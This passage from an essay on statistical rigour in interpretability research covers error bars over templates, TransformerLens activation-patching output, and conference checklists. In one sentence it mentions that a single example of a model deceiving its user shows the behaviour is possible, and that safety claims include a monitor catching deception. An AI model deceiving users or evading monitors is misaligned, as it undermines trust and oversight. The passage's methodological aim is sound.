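Researchers who can't get more seeds often compare different released models instead. Trott notes that these aren't a representative sample of possible models, because companies and laboratories build them for commercial or research purposes. Released models also come in families. *A Systematic Comparison of Multilingual Interpretability Methods Reveals Anisotropy-Driven Failures* (2026) bases its correlations on 21 models, including five from the BLOOM family and five from the OPT family. With 21 independent models, a correlation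 has to exceed 0.43 to be significant at the 5% level. If each of those two families counted only once, there would be 13 units and the threshold would be 0.55. The right threshold is probably somewhere in between. A random intercept for family would help estimate it, but the estimate would be rough with so few families.

Trott argues that a question can be important even if it is hard to study, and that researchers can respond to the shortage by choosing claims that suit the available models. For example, a study of where a head appears in the network needs several runs but no intermediate checkpoints. For a frontier model, the practical course is to limit the claim to that model. A variance component from small Pythia models is at best a rough guide to a frontier model.

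### Software that discards the prompts

According to *Hierarchical Bayesian Modelling Framework for AI Evaluation Statistics*, the UK AI Security Institute designed HiBayES, its package for mixed-effects models, specifically for logs from Inspect, the institute's evaluation software. Users can add code to read other data and fit other models, but researchers would have to write that code before they could use HiBayES for a patching study.

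The institute also had a cost motive that is weaker in interpretability. Luettgau and colleagues explain that a single agentic task can cost hundreds of dollars to run, so evaluators have to learn as much as possible from small datasets. Running another patched prompt costs almost nothing. Patching experiments are instead short of independently written templates and training runs, and standard patching output doesn't record either.

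TransformerLens, a widely used library for this research, has a helper function that patches every head in turn. As TransformerLens' *transformer_lens.patching* shows, the function returns one number for each type of activation, layer and head. For GPT-2 small that is 5 × 12 × 12, or 720 numbers, however many prompts the researcher used. The averaging takes place in a scoring function that the researcher supplies, which receives the outputs for all the prompts at once. A few lines are therefore enough to keep the individual results:

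```
scores = []
def metric(logits):
    diff = logits[rows, -1, right] - logits[rows, -1, wrong]
    scores.append(diff.cpu())
    return diff.mean()
```

`rows` holds the prompt indices, while `right` and `wrong` hold the two answer tokens for each prompt. The code assumes all the prompts end at the same position. With 1,000 prompts, the saved scores are 720,000 numbers, or about 3 megabytes.

Fitting a separate mixed-effects model for each of thousands of components would be slow, but it is often unnecessary. If every template has the same number of prompts, researchers can analyse template averages instead, which takes only a few array operations for all heads or edges at once. They then need a full mixed-effects model only for the few components the paper discusses, or for designs with several crossed factors.

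Results by word position are harder to compare across templates. The fifth word may be a name in one template and a verb in another, so averaging over "position 5" mixes words with different roles. Researchers first have to label each position by its role, such as "second name".

Other fields estimate uncertainty even with large arrays. Maleki, Sen and colleagues (2026), in *High-Dimensional Statistics*, review methods that neuroscientists and geneticists use when they have more features than samples. They argue that the number of features is rarely the fundamental obstacle if the data have a simple structure, for instance if only a few features matter. They also warn that a method can estimate effects well and still give invalid intervals. The review doesn't cover patching, so its methods would need testing on patching data.

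### Checklists and resistance to them

Reviewers could encourage better error bars, but the current rules require little. NeurIPS, one of the largest machine-learning conferences, requires authors to complete a checklist with their submission. In 2021, its only question on statistics was whether the authors had reported error bars. Authors are now asked to state which factors of variability the bars capture. The examples given include the split between training and test data and the initialization, but not the choice of prompts. A paper can therefore satisfy the checklist with error bars over three seeds of a sparse autoencoder while drawing conclusions about new prompts.

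The answers can also be vague. In *Retrieval is Enough* (2026), an interpretability paper, the justification is that all error bars are much smaller than the effects, which are all statistically significant, but it doesn't identify the source of variation. This one example doesn't show how common the problem is, and there seems to be no systematic survey of what error bars in interpretability papers cover. The audits of causal language didn't examine error bars.

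The instructions reproduced in *paper information checklist* also allow authors to answer "no" with a proper justification, such as the amount of computation error bars would require. That is a reasonable justification for not training more language models, but not for omitting an interval over templates. AISTATS, another machine-learning conference, requires a reproducibility checklist in the final version of an accepted paper but doesn't reject submissions for lacking one.

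Some researchers oppose stricter rules on principle. In *standard error of what now*, machine learning researcher Ben Recht (2025) calls the NeurIPS guidelines arbitrary and complains that nobody has shown they improve papers. He adds that the field's major advances came from trying what felt right, not from statistical tests. On a mathematics benchmark with 15 problems, he would just read the answers, because he finds it interesting if a machine solves even one.

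Recht's last point is correct for claims that something is possible. One example of a model deceiving its user proves that it can, and an interval would add nothing to that. But one example can't support a claim about what usually or always happens, and many claims in safety research are of this kind, such as that a monitor catches deception or that a circuit controls refusals.

Other researchers have more specific reasons. Van der Wal and colleagues, for example, identified unusual training runs with a two-standard-deviation rule and explain in a footnote that a formal test would have required more tasks. Their choice was sensible given the small sample.

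The one rule Recht (2025) supports, in *metascience of pull requests*, is a stronger norm of openness in code, data and models. If authors released the result for every prompt, readers who care about grouping could calculate their own intervals, and authors who don't care about it wouldn't have to learn extra statistics.

### The smallest useful step

The minimum data release for a patching paper is one row for each prompt pair and reported component, with the template, the model and the raw logit differences from the clean, corrupted and patched runs. Readers can use the raw values to check whether a few prompts with small denominators dominate the normalised average. If one script or language model generated several templates from a single idea, another column should identify that idea, because those templates may not be independent.

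Researchers should also name the target population. Joshi and colleagues already ask for most of this in the last two items of their checklist, which cover what the researchers varied to test robustness and what the claim applies to "and not beyond".

The interval should be calculated from the groups that match the claim. Suppose a researcher writes 12 templates with 50 prompts each, and the template averages have a mean of 0.30 and a standard deviation of 0.14. The standard error is 0.14/√12, or 0.04, and the paper could report: "In GPT-2 small, patching this head restored 0.30 of the logit difference on average (95% interval for new templates of this kind: 0.21 to 0.39)." This takes one line of arithmetic and no mixed-effects model. With only one template, the researcher can still give an interval for new prompts from that template, but should say that the study can't estimate how much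 the effect would vary with the wording.
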